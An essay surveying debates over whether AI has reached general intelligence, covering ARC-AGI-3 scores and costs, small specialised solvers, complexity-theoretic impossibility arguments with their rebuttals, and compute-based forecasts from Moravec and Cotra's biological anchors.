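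It is hard to say which setup gives the fairer score. A person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage that no human player had. But a generally intelligent player with a notebook should be able to keep adequate notes, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. The adapted harness supplies no knowledge of the games, though, so the model still had to discover every rule. The 100% score with that harness is therefore a fair measure of what GPT-6.2 Astra can work out, while the 70.3% score with the standard harness measures how well it copes when it has to organise its own memory.

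The number of actions GPT-6 Astra took is more surprising than its score. With the adapted harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as few actions as a person does. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure for longer, because it thought a machine might finish a game but would have to explore much more first.

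Ilya Sutskever has complained that models learn from examples much less efficiently than people. This is still true of training, but within a single game GPT-6 Astra learned new rules from less experience than people needed. If pretraining stands in for evolution, as Andrej Karpathy suggested, then learning within a game is the kind to compare with a person's learning.

The 99.9% run was still expensive, at $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts. Most of that fee pays for the player's time. The energy a player's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and cost almost twice as much to run as it did at the highest reasoning setting, presumably because it took so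 many more moves.

### Tiny solvers

Small models can also solve some ARC puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025, describes the Tiny Recursive Model. This model has about 7 million parameters (Llama 3.1 has about 60,000 times as many) and repeatedly passes its draft answer through the same small network to correct it. It scored 45% on the first version of ARC and 8% on the second.

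Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small transformer that does about as well. Training it from random parameters takes an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card and costs 67 cents. The card can do roughly 10^18 FLOP in that time, about a billionth of the reported training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Another small system, CompressARC, has no training before the test and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It still solves 20% to 34% of the first version, depending on the puzzle set.

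These networks match neither route exactly. Like large models, they start with few built-in specialisations, but they use hardly any computation. This is possible because the puzzles are so narrow. Vakde notes that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so about a thousand examples are enough to teach the core knowledge that ARC requires. A network trained only on those examples learns nothing about other subjects.

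AlexNot is a clearer example of the copying route. Case and Danger built it without a neural network, as they describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They wrote detectors for the basic patterns of core knowledge by hand, and the program searches for short combinations of them that explain the examples. Anyone can read its reasoning, and it runs on an ordinary processor.

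| System | Where its knowledge comes from | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot (2026) | Core knowledge written by hand | 13.3% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC (2025) | A small language model and practice puzzles | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | General training | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | General training and repeated revision | 54% | $30 |

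NVARC won the 2025 competition, and the other scores in the table come from different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is rough. Poetiq's system scored about four times as high as AlexNot but cost more than 800,000 times as much. Hand-written core knowledge is extremely cheap to use when it fits a puzzle, but the hand-written detectors didn't fit most puzzles. Combining AlexNot with NVARC gave 31.5%, which suggests that each could solve puzzles the other couldn't.

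The costs also leave out training, the most expensive part of a large model. A company that only wanted to solve ARC puzzles would be foolish to use 10^26 FLOP to train one. But the same training also produced a system that can draft a contract or debug a program, so only a tiny share of the training cost should be attributed to ARC. AlexNot's approach has also been extended to finding equations that describe measurements, which makes it more versatile than Deep Blue, though it is clearly not a general intelligence.

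Compact systems kept improving in 2026. Faisal reports that the year's competition winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% on the second version of ARC with an offline solution. He also reports that a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. If a specialised system can do nearly as well on these puzzles as GPT-6.2 Astra, a high ARC score is not in itself a sign of general intelligence, though it means more for a model that wasn't built to solve puzzles.

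### The case that general intelligence is here

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California, San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached general intelligence. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. "For the first time in human history, we are no longer alone" in having it, they wrote, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

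The argument that AI is already generally intelligent holds machines to the standard we use for people. No person is an expert in everything, and people make silly mistakes, forget things and fall for illusions. We still call them generally intelligent based on what they say and do, without examining their brains. A system that can discuss law, solve mathematics problems and write working programs has given us more evidence of breadth than most people we meet. On this view, critics who demand perfection, or a mind that works like ours, are asking for something other than general intelligence.

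The argument is strong against anyone who treats a single blunder as decisive, but weaker for tasks that people consistently do well and machines consistently do poorly. Most adults can learn a new job over several months, remember what happened last week and cook a meal in someone else's kitchen. A comparison based on exams and conversation hardly counts these abilities, which is the bias that Pothos and Widdows described.

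In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) challenged claims by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about GPT-6 Astra being AGI. Marcus called its success at ARC impressive but no proof of AGI. He expected it to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He thought nobody outside the company knew how robust its abilities were.

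Marcus also felt vindicated. He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and GPT-6 Astra had invented a compact, algebra-like notation while playing the games to record where objects were and what each control did. The notation supports that argument but not his earlier view that engineers must work out which mental mechanisms to build in, since as far as outsiders can tell the model came up with the notation by itself.

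### Strange intelligence and a scorecard

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think both sides are misled by picturing intelligence as a single scale, with mice near the bottom, people further up, and AI climbing past them. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. There are many ways to be broad, and no principled way to combine them into one number. AI has different combinations of strengths and weaknesses from people and familiar animals, so it may be far better than us at one task and fail at another that seems easier.

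If they are right, an obvious mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, because a strange intelligence would make mistakes that look absurd to us. By the same reasoning, an excellent score on one kind of test shows little about the system's other abilities. That is a reason not to treat an ARC score, high or low, as settling whether a system is generally intelligent. The writer Ethan Mollick seems to have had similarly uneven abilities in mind when he called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz reports.

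A defender could use this idea to excuse any failure as mere strangeness. To prevent that, somebody has to list the abilities that matter before testing for them. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did so in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They took a well-educated adult as the standard and drew on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities based on a century of testing. They chose ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision and speed, and made each worth 10% of the total score.

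GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got most of the marks for knowledge, reading and mathematics, but none for storing new long-term memories. These scores are old, and models have since improved greatly at reasoning about new problems, as ARC shows. Memory is a different kind of gap, because a deployed model can save notes but doesn't usually get better at a job by doing it for six months.

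Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, could form almost no new memories of facts or events for the rest of his life. His IQ remained above average, and people who met him had no doubt that he was intelligent. But he needed others to look after him and could not have learned a profession. His case suggests that a mind without lasting new memories can look generally intelligent in a conversation yet fall well short of general competence over a year. Giving memory 10% of the marks hides this, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to learn anything permanently.

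### Moving goalposts, or testing the wrong thing

People who think AI is already generally intelligent accuse sceptics of changing the test whenever a machine passes it. They have some grounds for this. Passing the Turing test was once supposed to settle the question, but few people changed their minds when GPT-4.5 passed it. ARC was supposed to require new ideas, not just greater scale. After models solved the first version, its makers produced a second and then a third, and according to Faisal they plan to release a fourth in early 2027.

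Sceptics reply that the old tests measured the wrong thing. They point out that GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA at passing for a person, so the Turing test doesn't track ability. A 67-cent network can solve nearly half of the first ARC, so ARC can't require general intelligence either. When ARC Prize launched the third version, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after GPT-6 Astra's success. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike ordinary life.

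Predicting results in advance is the best protection against both charges, and the sceptics have predicted badly. ARC's makers expected machines to need many more actions than people, and were proved wrong within six months. A model came close to solving the first version of ARC after five years, the second after little more than one, and the third after half a year. Each new version was a sincere attempt to find tasks that people do easily and machines can't. If such tasks keep getting harder to find, that is evidence of generality, whatever one thinks of any single test.

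It also matters that nobody had to build a new system for each task. Deep Blue could only play chess. The general models that solve ARC's games also write software, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge used one of them, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. People would ordinarily infer that a person who could do all this was generally intelligent. That inference is less safe for a machine trained on so much human writing, but new games with unstated rules are a reasonable check on that worry, and the best models passed it.

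The case that AI now looks generally intelligent is strong for computer-based intellectual work that takes hours or days. It is weaker for learning a job over months, and weaker still for housework, where Figure's robots often failed. Most adults can do both, so these are large gaps.

The fourth ARC may not help to measure them. Its makers are aiming at what they call the invention gap, or tasks that require a new idea. The test will follow the same principle as the first three if ordinary people can solve those tasks, but if only inventors can, a machine could fail it and still be as generally intelligent as most of the people who judge the machine.

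## Arguments that human-like AI is too hard to find or learn

AI systems still can't learn a job over months as most adults can, and their builders expect more computation and better methods to fix this. Two arguments from computational complexity, the mathematical study of how much computation it takes to solve problems, suggest that these won't be enough. According to an essay from 2015, one part of the human mind is too hard for any practical search to find. In 2024, six researchers published a theorem that they argue shows no machine can learn, in a realistic amount of time, to behave like a person.

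### Timetabling forty exams

Suppose a school has to fit 40 exams into three time slots, and two exams can't share a slot if any student takes both. There are 3^40, or about 10^19, ways to place the exams. A computer that checked a million a second would need about 385,000 years to try them all, and each extra exam would triple the time.

A problem is tractable if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and intractable otherwise. If that number is n³, for example, 40 exams take only 64,000 steps. Exam timetabling is probably intractable, because it is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions, like a finished timetable, are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. Nearly all experts think that some problems in NP have no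 fast method, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

These labels describe the worst case, and most cases may be much easier. Suppose each pair of exams has an even chance of clashing. Four exams that all clash with one another can't fit into three slots. There are 91,390 ways to choose four exams from 40, and each group has a 1 in 64 chance of all clashing, so we should expect about 1,400 such groups. A computer will find one almost immediately and report that no timetable exists.

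Special structure can help just as much. If teachers rule out one slot for every exam, each exam has only two left. Placing one exam then forces some of the exams that clash with it into their other slot, and those force others. If this leads to a contradiction, the school tries the first exam's other slot. The school never needs more than 80 tries, whichever exams clash.

Computational Complexity's June 2026 blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* argues that AI and other advances have brought most of the practical benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbreakable. Codes are an exception because their designers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case. Both arguments against the compute route depend heavily on whether finding general intelligence is more like breaking a code or drawing up a typical timetable.

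### A mind with one lucky part

The earlier argument, in Squark's *Computation complexity of AGI design* (2015), starts by comparing general intelligence to the hardest problems in NP. Mathematics seems to rule out methods that are "too good to be true", and a generally intelligent machine would resemble such a method, since people could give it any problem. Squark also points to Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of making predictions that considers every program that might have produced the data. If each program may run for at most T steps, the procedure takes about T × 2^T steps. A device that solved NP-hard problems quickly would make this limited version practical.

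Brains presumably contain no such device, so Squark claims that intelligence is too hard to design, not that it is too hard to run. Squark conjectures that the time needed to find a highly intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length. Squark proposes measuring the difficulty as ℓ + log₂ t, where ℓ is the length of a program that produces the intelligent one and t is that first program's running time. This is the logarithm of 2^ℓ × t, the time that Levin's universal search would need.

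But evolution also had limited computation, and it produced human intelligence. Squark argues that it succeeded by chance somewhere in an infinite universe, and that we find ourselves there because of a selection effect, since we could only exist where it had succeeded.

The timing of human evolution is a problem for this explanation. Lucky steps should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, yet much seems to have changed in the few million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Squark therefore proposes that the mind has two modules. Natural selection could improve the easy module steadily. The hard module appeared once, by chance, in a chimp-like ancestor, where it replaced a crude mechanism that had done the same job. Selection then quickly adapted the easy module to work with the hard one, so one lucky step was enough.

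If Squark is right, builders can't expect to find the hard module on their own. They would have to extract it from the human brain, and could then improve the easy module or write a new one. Squark thought this would take a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### What readers objected to

Several readers answered that people solve a wide range of problems imperfectly, and that a machine could do the same without being the best possible program of its length. Good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, are often easy to find. Squark mostly agreed, though another reader pointed out that for some NP-hard problems even good approximations can't be found efficiently if P ≠ NP. Nobody in the discussion could show whether designing a mind is a problem of this harder kind.

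Squark also accepted that exponential growth doesn't show how hard a problem is at any particular size. Even if the conjecture is true, the problem might still be feasible to solve at the size needed for human-level intelligence.

Another objection was that a measure of intelligence based on short descriptions may be a poor guide to what real minds can do. A strong cipher with a short key produces a stream of digits that no practical program can predict, but the measure counts this as an easy problem because the stream has a short description. Squark replied that a problem nobody can solve doesn't affect the ranking, just as an impossible exam question doesn't change who comes top.

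Readers also doubted that the hard step came between chimpanzees and people. In 2015, software was better at chess, quiz questions and logistics, which chimpanzees can't do, than at recognising objects in a jungle or controlling limbs, which chimpanzees do well. This suggests the hard step came earlier. Squark was less sure when the step occurred than that it occurred. But placing it earlier creates a problem, because clever animals such as crows and octopuses evolved on separate branches.

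One reader made a point that I think is the most useful to a builder.

Even if evolution got lucky, a human brain grows reliably from a genome. Builders who understood how that process organises a brain would not need any luck. Like Squark's argument, this one implies that builders should study the brain, but they could copy the way it develops instead of a finished hard module.

Squark later called the essay's treatment of the selection effect "unforgivably oversimplified", after reading Shulman and Bostrom, but kept the conclusion.

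Squark wrote that the hard step must lie beyond whatever AI software could do, and gave proving theorems as an example of creative work that software failed at. Models have since proved major theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove, so much less of human thought is left for the hard module to explain. A defender could reply that the models got the hard module second-hand, by learning from what people wrote. But then builders don't have to take brains apart, because they can use learning from human behaviour instead, which is the kind of learning the 2024 theorem is about.

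### Dr. Ingenia's problem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of what people do. They make the job as easy as they can. The data contain no errors, Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program definitely exists.

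Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. The engineer can draw examples from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair turns up. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the chance that a random behaviour would be suitable. If 5 behaviours out of 100 are suitable, that chance is 5%. The program has to beat it by ε(n), which can be as small as 1/n or 1 over any other fixed power of n. With situations of 1,000 bits, a score of 5.1% could be enough. The learning method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success is also at least 1 over some fixed power of n.

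The "Ingenia Theorem" states that AI-by-Learning is intractable despite this very low bar.

The proof is a reduction. It shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable. In this problem, a solver can draw examples, each consisting of a string of bits x and a single bit y. Either some small, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must determine which. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no tractable method can do this, given standard assumptions similar to P ≠ NP.

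Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour, test the resulting program on fresh examples, and repeat this many times, keeping the best score. If a perfect program exists, the method should eventually produce one that does clearly better than chance, which is impossible if no perfect program exists. The best score would therefore quickly show whether a perfect program exists. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast learning method can't exist.

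Van Rooij and colleagues think any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one whole ability such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys" that look human only until someone tests them rigorously. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if engineers could make the pieces and join them quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, but reject the belief that people can therefore build a mind in practice. They would rather use computer science to test theories of how minds work.

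### One symbol, two meanings

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied within weeks in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but the proof allows D to be any distribution that an efficient program could generate. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction doesn't work.

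The fact that some distributions are unlearnable doesn't show that human behaviour is, because human behaviour is a highly structured special case. People's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. Such structure can make a hard problem easier. Scheduling exams, for instance, is NP-hard in general but easy when each exam has only two possible slots.

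Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, but convolutional networks had done so successfully by 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The proof does show that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. One example is a cryptographic hash function, which thoroughly scrambles its input. Anyone who has the algorithm can run it, but studying examples of its output won't reveal how it works.

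Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out scrambling procedures with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes some unlearnable examples. If a person encodes messages with a secret key, a machine without the key can't predict the result, but neither could another person, so failing at this wouldn't make the machine less human-like. If the data included the person's working, or program code for the procedure, learning the procedure could become easy. A successful repair would need a precise mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for a learner's built-in assumptions, since the right ones can make a hopeless search manageable.

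Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, but he adds that it doesn't show that human behaviour is learnable. Structure helps only a learner that can exploit it. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* makes this point about simple rules of thumb. If famous competitors usually win, betting on the famous one is a good rule, but a learner or natural selection may be unable to find it in reasonable time. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether machines can find the structure in human behaviour.

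### What trained systems have already learned

Some experiments closely fit the theorem's definitions. In Go, for example, a position is a situation and a player's move is a behaviour. AlphaGo's first network predicted strong players' moves 57% of the time, whereas guessing at random among about 250 legal moves would succeed about 0.4% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof does not depend on how broad the task is, though they would call a board game too narrow to count. Language models make similar predictions for text on almost any subject.

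Van Rooij and colleagues expected this reply. They argue that impressive systems still go wrong in "exponentially many situations". This is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because a system that got 99% of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible 100-bit situations right would still get about 10^28 wrong. Their better point is that careful tests reveal differences between machines and people. Machines do make mistakes that no person would make, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

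In 2026, the journal that had published the theorem published Guerzhoy's reply. In June, van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, whose main text doesn't address his objection. Van Rooij said in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that companies wouldn't get close to human-level cognition even with astronomical resources.

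Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach a similar conclusion without using computational complexity. They argue that minds and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no model we could build can capture, partly because their past behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they will do next. They dismiss high benchmark scores because test questions leak into training data and companies optimise for the tests. Leaks are a real problem, but they can't explain AI proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. A machine also doesn't have to model the world perfectly to look generally intelligent, since people don't model it perfectly either.

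Children are also a problem for a broad reading of the theorem. They learn to behave like the people they observe. The theorem covers every learning method, so if it applied to human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how children do this. They succeed because they don't need to be able to learn every behaviour that an efficient program could generate, and they start with priors that suit the behaviour they will meet. A machine needs suitable priors too, but the theorem gives no reason to think that only a brain can supply them.

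Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, connects the kind of pessimism based on the theorem with Squark's. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who believes both that the physical world produced human language and that producing creatures capable of it is intractable must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that such an unlikely event happened.

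Van Rooij and colleagues could avoid this choice by pointing out that evolution never had to solve Dr. Ingenia's problem. Evolution had no examples of human behaviour to imitate, and the result could have been any sufficiently capable animal. But builders can avoid the problem in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn by solving problems and having its answers checked, without having to match what people would have done.

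Even a repaired theorem would not establish how much computation a human-level machine would require. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory sets no practical limits on AI, because its results mostly describe how fully general methods behave as problems grow without end. Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate this objection and claim that only trivially simple situations would be feasible, but their theorem does not give the problem size at which the computation becomes infeasible. Human brains have a fixed size and use a limited amount of computation, so estimates for a comparable machine have to come from brains and existing machines.

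## Forecasts built on the brain's computation

Predicting when machines will match people requires knowing how much computation that takes and how fast usable computation is growing. Forecasters can estimate the growth from chip prices and company budgets, but nobody knows the amount needed, so they have often based their estimates of it on biology. The best-known forecast of this kind used six estimates, the largest of which was 10^17 times the smallest. Much of that spread comes from different assumptions about how much of evolution's work AI developers would have to repeat.

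### What Moravec predicted

Hans Moravec made forecasts of this kind from the 1970s. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and only the right theory was missing. Moravec was working on robot vision, where a computer could take hours to match the views from two cameras. He concluded that the machines were about a million times too slow.

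In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that a brain does about 10^13 operations a second. He compared the retina with computer vision programs, then scaled up by the number of neurons. Later writers disagree about when he expected human-level AI based on this estimate. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec predict it for about 2010, while others say Moravec's date was 2028.

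In his 1988 book, Moravec predicted that a $10 million laboratory supercomputer would be fast enough for humanlike performance before 2010, and a personal computer by 2030. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he says the 1988 forecast was for humanlike performance from a $10,000 computer in 40 years, or by 2028. The 1988 book also opens with his belief that robots with human intelligence will be common "within fifty years", in a line Kirkus Reviews quoted at the time.

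For his next book, *Robot* (1999), Moravec scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by neuron count, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gives the calculation. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a robot needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14.

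Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at about a thirtieth of its full efficiency when playing chess, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the check shows only that his estimate isn't absurd.

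He now expected $1,000 computers to be fast enough by about 2030 and humanlike machines to arrive by about 2040. The extra decade came from a plan for four generations of robots, each taking ten years, with abilities like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a person.

The hardware forecasts were good. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached 10^13 operations a second in 2008, but Moravec describes a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that reached that speed in 2004 and cost about $6 million. By 2020, a $10,000 graphics processor was ten times faster.

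Moravec's dates for humanlike machines have not yet passed. He assumed that software would keep up with hardware, as it had in robot vision and in programs that read printed text. Robin Hanson questioned this assumption in a published exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998). He noted that if progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, a laboratory could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

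Moravec's figures also covered only the computation needed to run a mind. In 1998 he expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, but he based his forecast date on the price of the computer inside the robot. Later forecasters based their dates on the cost of training.

### Cotra's six estimates

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with that year's methods, and when someone could afford it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the report step by step in *Biological Anchors* (2022). An anchor is a biological quantity used as a starting point for a guess.

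The smallest estimate treats a human childhood as a training run. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s for about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, does

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

This sum leaves out the computation that evolution did before the child was born, so it applies if builders can give a machine a learning method and priors as good as a newborn's. Cotra thought machines would learn less efficiently than brains, so she multiplied the figure by about 1,000, as Steven Byrnes explains in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). Even the resulting 10^27 FLOP seemed too low to her, because it implied a good chance that companies could already have afforded to train transformative AI, and none had.

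Three more estimates assume an artificial neural network about as large as a brain. Cotra assumed it would use 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, and have about 10^15 parameters, some 2,500 times as many as Llama 3.1. She then estimated how many training examples it would need, based on how existing networks improve with data. It would need a great many because such a network starts with almost nothing built in.

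The computation needed for each example depends on the "horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. This is immediate when the task is predicting the next word, but might take years when the task is planning a new factory. Cotra used short, medium and long horizons, which gave totals of 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP.

Even the short-horizon network needs about three million years of experience (10^30 FLOP at 10^16 FLOP/s, or 10^14 seconds), compared with 30 years for a person. Most of the gap between this estimate and the lifetime figure therefore comes from the network's poor sample efficiency, and only a factor of ten comes from the computation it does per second.

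The genome estimate assumes that builders search for a compact set of instructions that grows into a good learner, as evolution did. Cotra treated the genome's 750 megabytes as 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. To test a change to the instructions, a builder would have to let a brain grow up and see how well it does. If the search needs about one lifetime of 10^24 FLOP for each parameter, the total is roughly

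7.5 × 10^8 × 10^24 ≈ 10^33 FLOP.

This simplifies her calculation but gives the same figure. Under this approach, a builder has to discover the inherited specialisations but can leave the rest to learning. Alexander found the estimate strange, partly because so much of the genome describes things other than the brain, such as kidneys.

The largest estimate is 10^41 FLOP, the computation done by all nervous systems since they first evolved. It assumes that AI developers have no better method than repeating evolution's entire search.

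| Estimate | What the builder starts with | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The equivalent of a newborn's brain | 10^24, or 10^27 with Cotra's adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A general design and quick feedback | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with slower feedback | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with very slow feedback | 10^36 | 15% |
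| Genome | A way to grow brains from short instructions | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | A way to vary and select animals | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements of how plausible each estimate is. They add up to 90%, and Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that she kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. Nearly two-thirds of the weight is on networks that start with few built-in specialisations, so the forecast was mainly about the compute route.

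### From FLOP to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. A training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost 10^16 dollars, more than 100 times the world's annual economic output. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Every two to three years, better methods would halve the computation needed. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of a country's annual output.

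If falling prices and better methods each halve the cost of training every 2.5 years, together they halve it every 15 months. Over 20 years, 16 halvings would reduce the cost from $10^16 to about $150 billion by 2040. Cotra's spending trend reaches roughly the same level that year, so a company could afford the training.

Her overall median was later, partly because she put 35% of the weight on larger amounts of computation. Alexander reports her forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra (2022) rounds the median to 2050 in *two year update on my personal ai timelines*.

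Alexander gave more weight to the lifetime estimate, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of output, and assumed faster progress in methods and a slower fall in prices, among other changes. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some of the changes cancelled out. But this test couldn't show what would happen if several of Cotra's growth rates were wrong in the same direction.

### Yudkowsky and the 20-watt computer

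Yudkowsky's main objection was that knowing how much computation a brain does is almost no help in estimating how much AI needs. The amount AI needs depends on how well people understand intelligence, and nobody can graph that understanding or say how much computation each level of it would save.

Yudkowsky compared the argument with one about energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He thinks they will use computation just as differently, and that knowing little about how either uses it doesn't help the argument, because "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock".

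The energy comparison is a good reason to distrust any single figure taken from biology, but it goes too far. Extra computation has repeatedly improved AI systems, from Go programs to language models, while extra power does nothing for a chip that already has enough. So forecasters have a reason to measure progress in FLOP, even if the brain is a poor guide to how many an AI system would need.

Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's figures were probably too high. He thought that AI researchers with an unlimited computer in 1960 might have reached human-level AI fastest by rerunning evolution on it. Modern training methods cut the computation needed by perhaps ten orders of magnitude. Since people rarely forget how to do things, the requirement should keep falling from the amount evolution used towards the amount one brain uses, and could eventually fall below it.

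Cotra's model assumed that methods would improve steadily, halving the computation needed every 2.5 years, which is a factor of about 4,000 over 30 years. Yudkowsky instead expected AI researchers to switch to a different approach, as they had with deep learning. Under the new approach, the number of parameters in a brain-sized network might not matter at all.

In reply to Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman argued that computation deserves the most attention because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, and the number of researchers by only a few. Researchers also tend to find new methods once they have enough computing power for experiments. Mark Xu added that every method has a range in which more computation helps, and that new methods matter largely because they extend this range. Vanessa Kosoy was not convinced that performance would keep rising smoothly with computation when one method replaced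 another.

Computer chess results that Paul Christiano reported in the same discussion show why they found this hard to settle. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation that the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. But methods mattered more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the 1995 programs could not have reached it on any realistic hardware. The size of "algorithmic progress" therefore depends on which level of performance a forecaster asks about.

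Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the median date in Cotra's 2020 report, about 2050, because it fit Platt's law. The law, a joke with some truth in it, is that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. Matthew Barnett tested it on past forecasts and found that the typical one was 25 years away, but only after he left out every date beyond 2100. Moravec's forecasts fit the law less well than people have assumed, since in his 1988 book he put humanlike machines 40 years away, not 22.

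### Birds and aeroplanes

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued that the brain's complexity and efficiency are very weak evidence that AI will take a long time, although many people expect it to for those reasons. Evolution tends to produce complicated designs even when a simple one would do. If a plain neural network ten times the size of a brain were enough for human-level AI, the human brain would still look as it does now.

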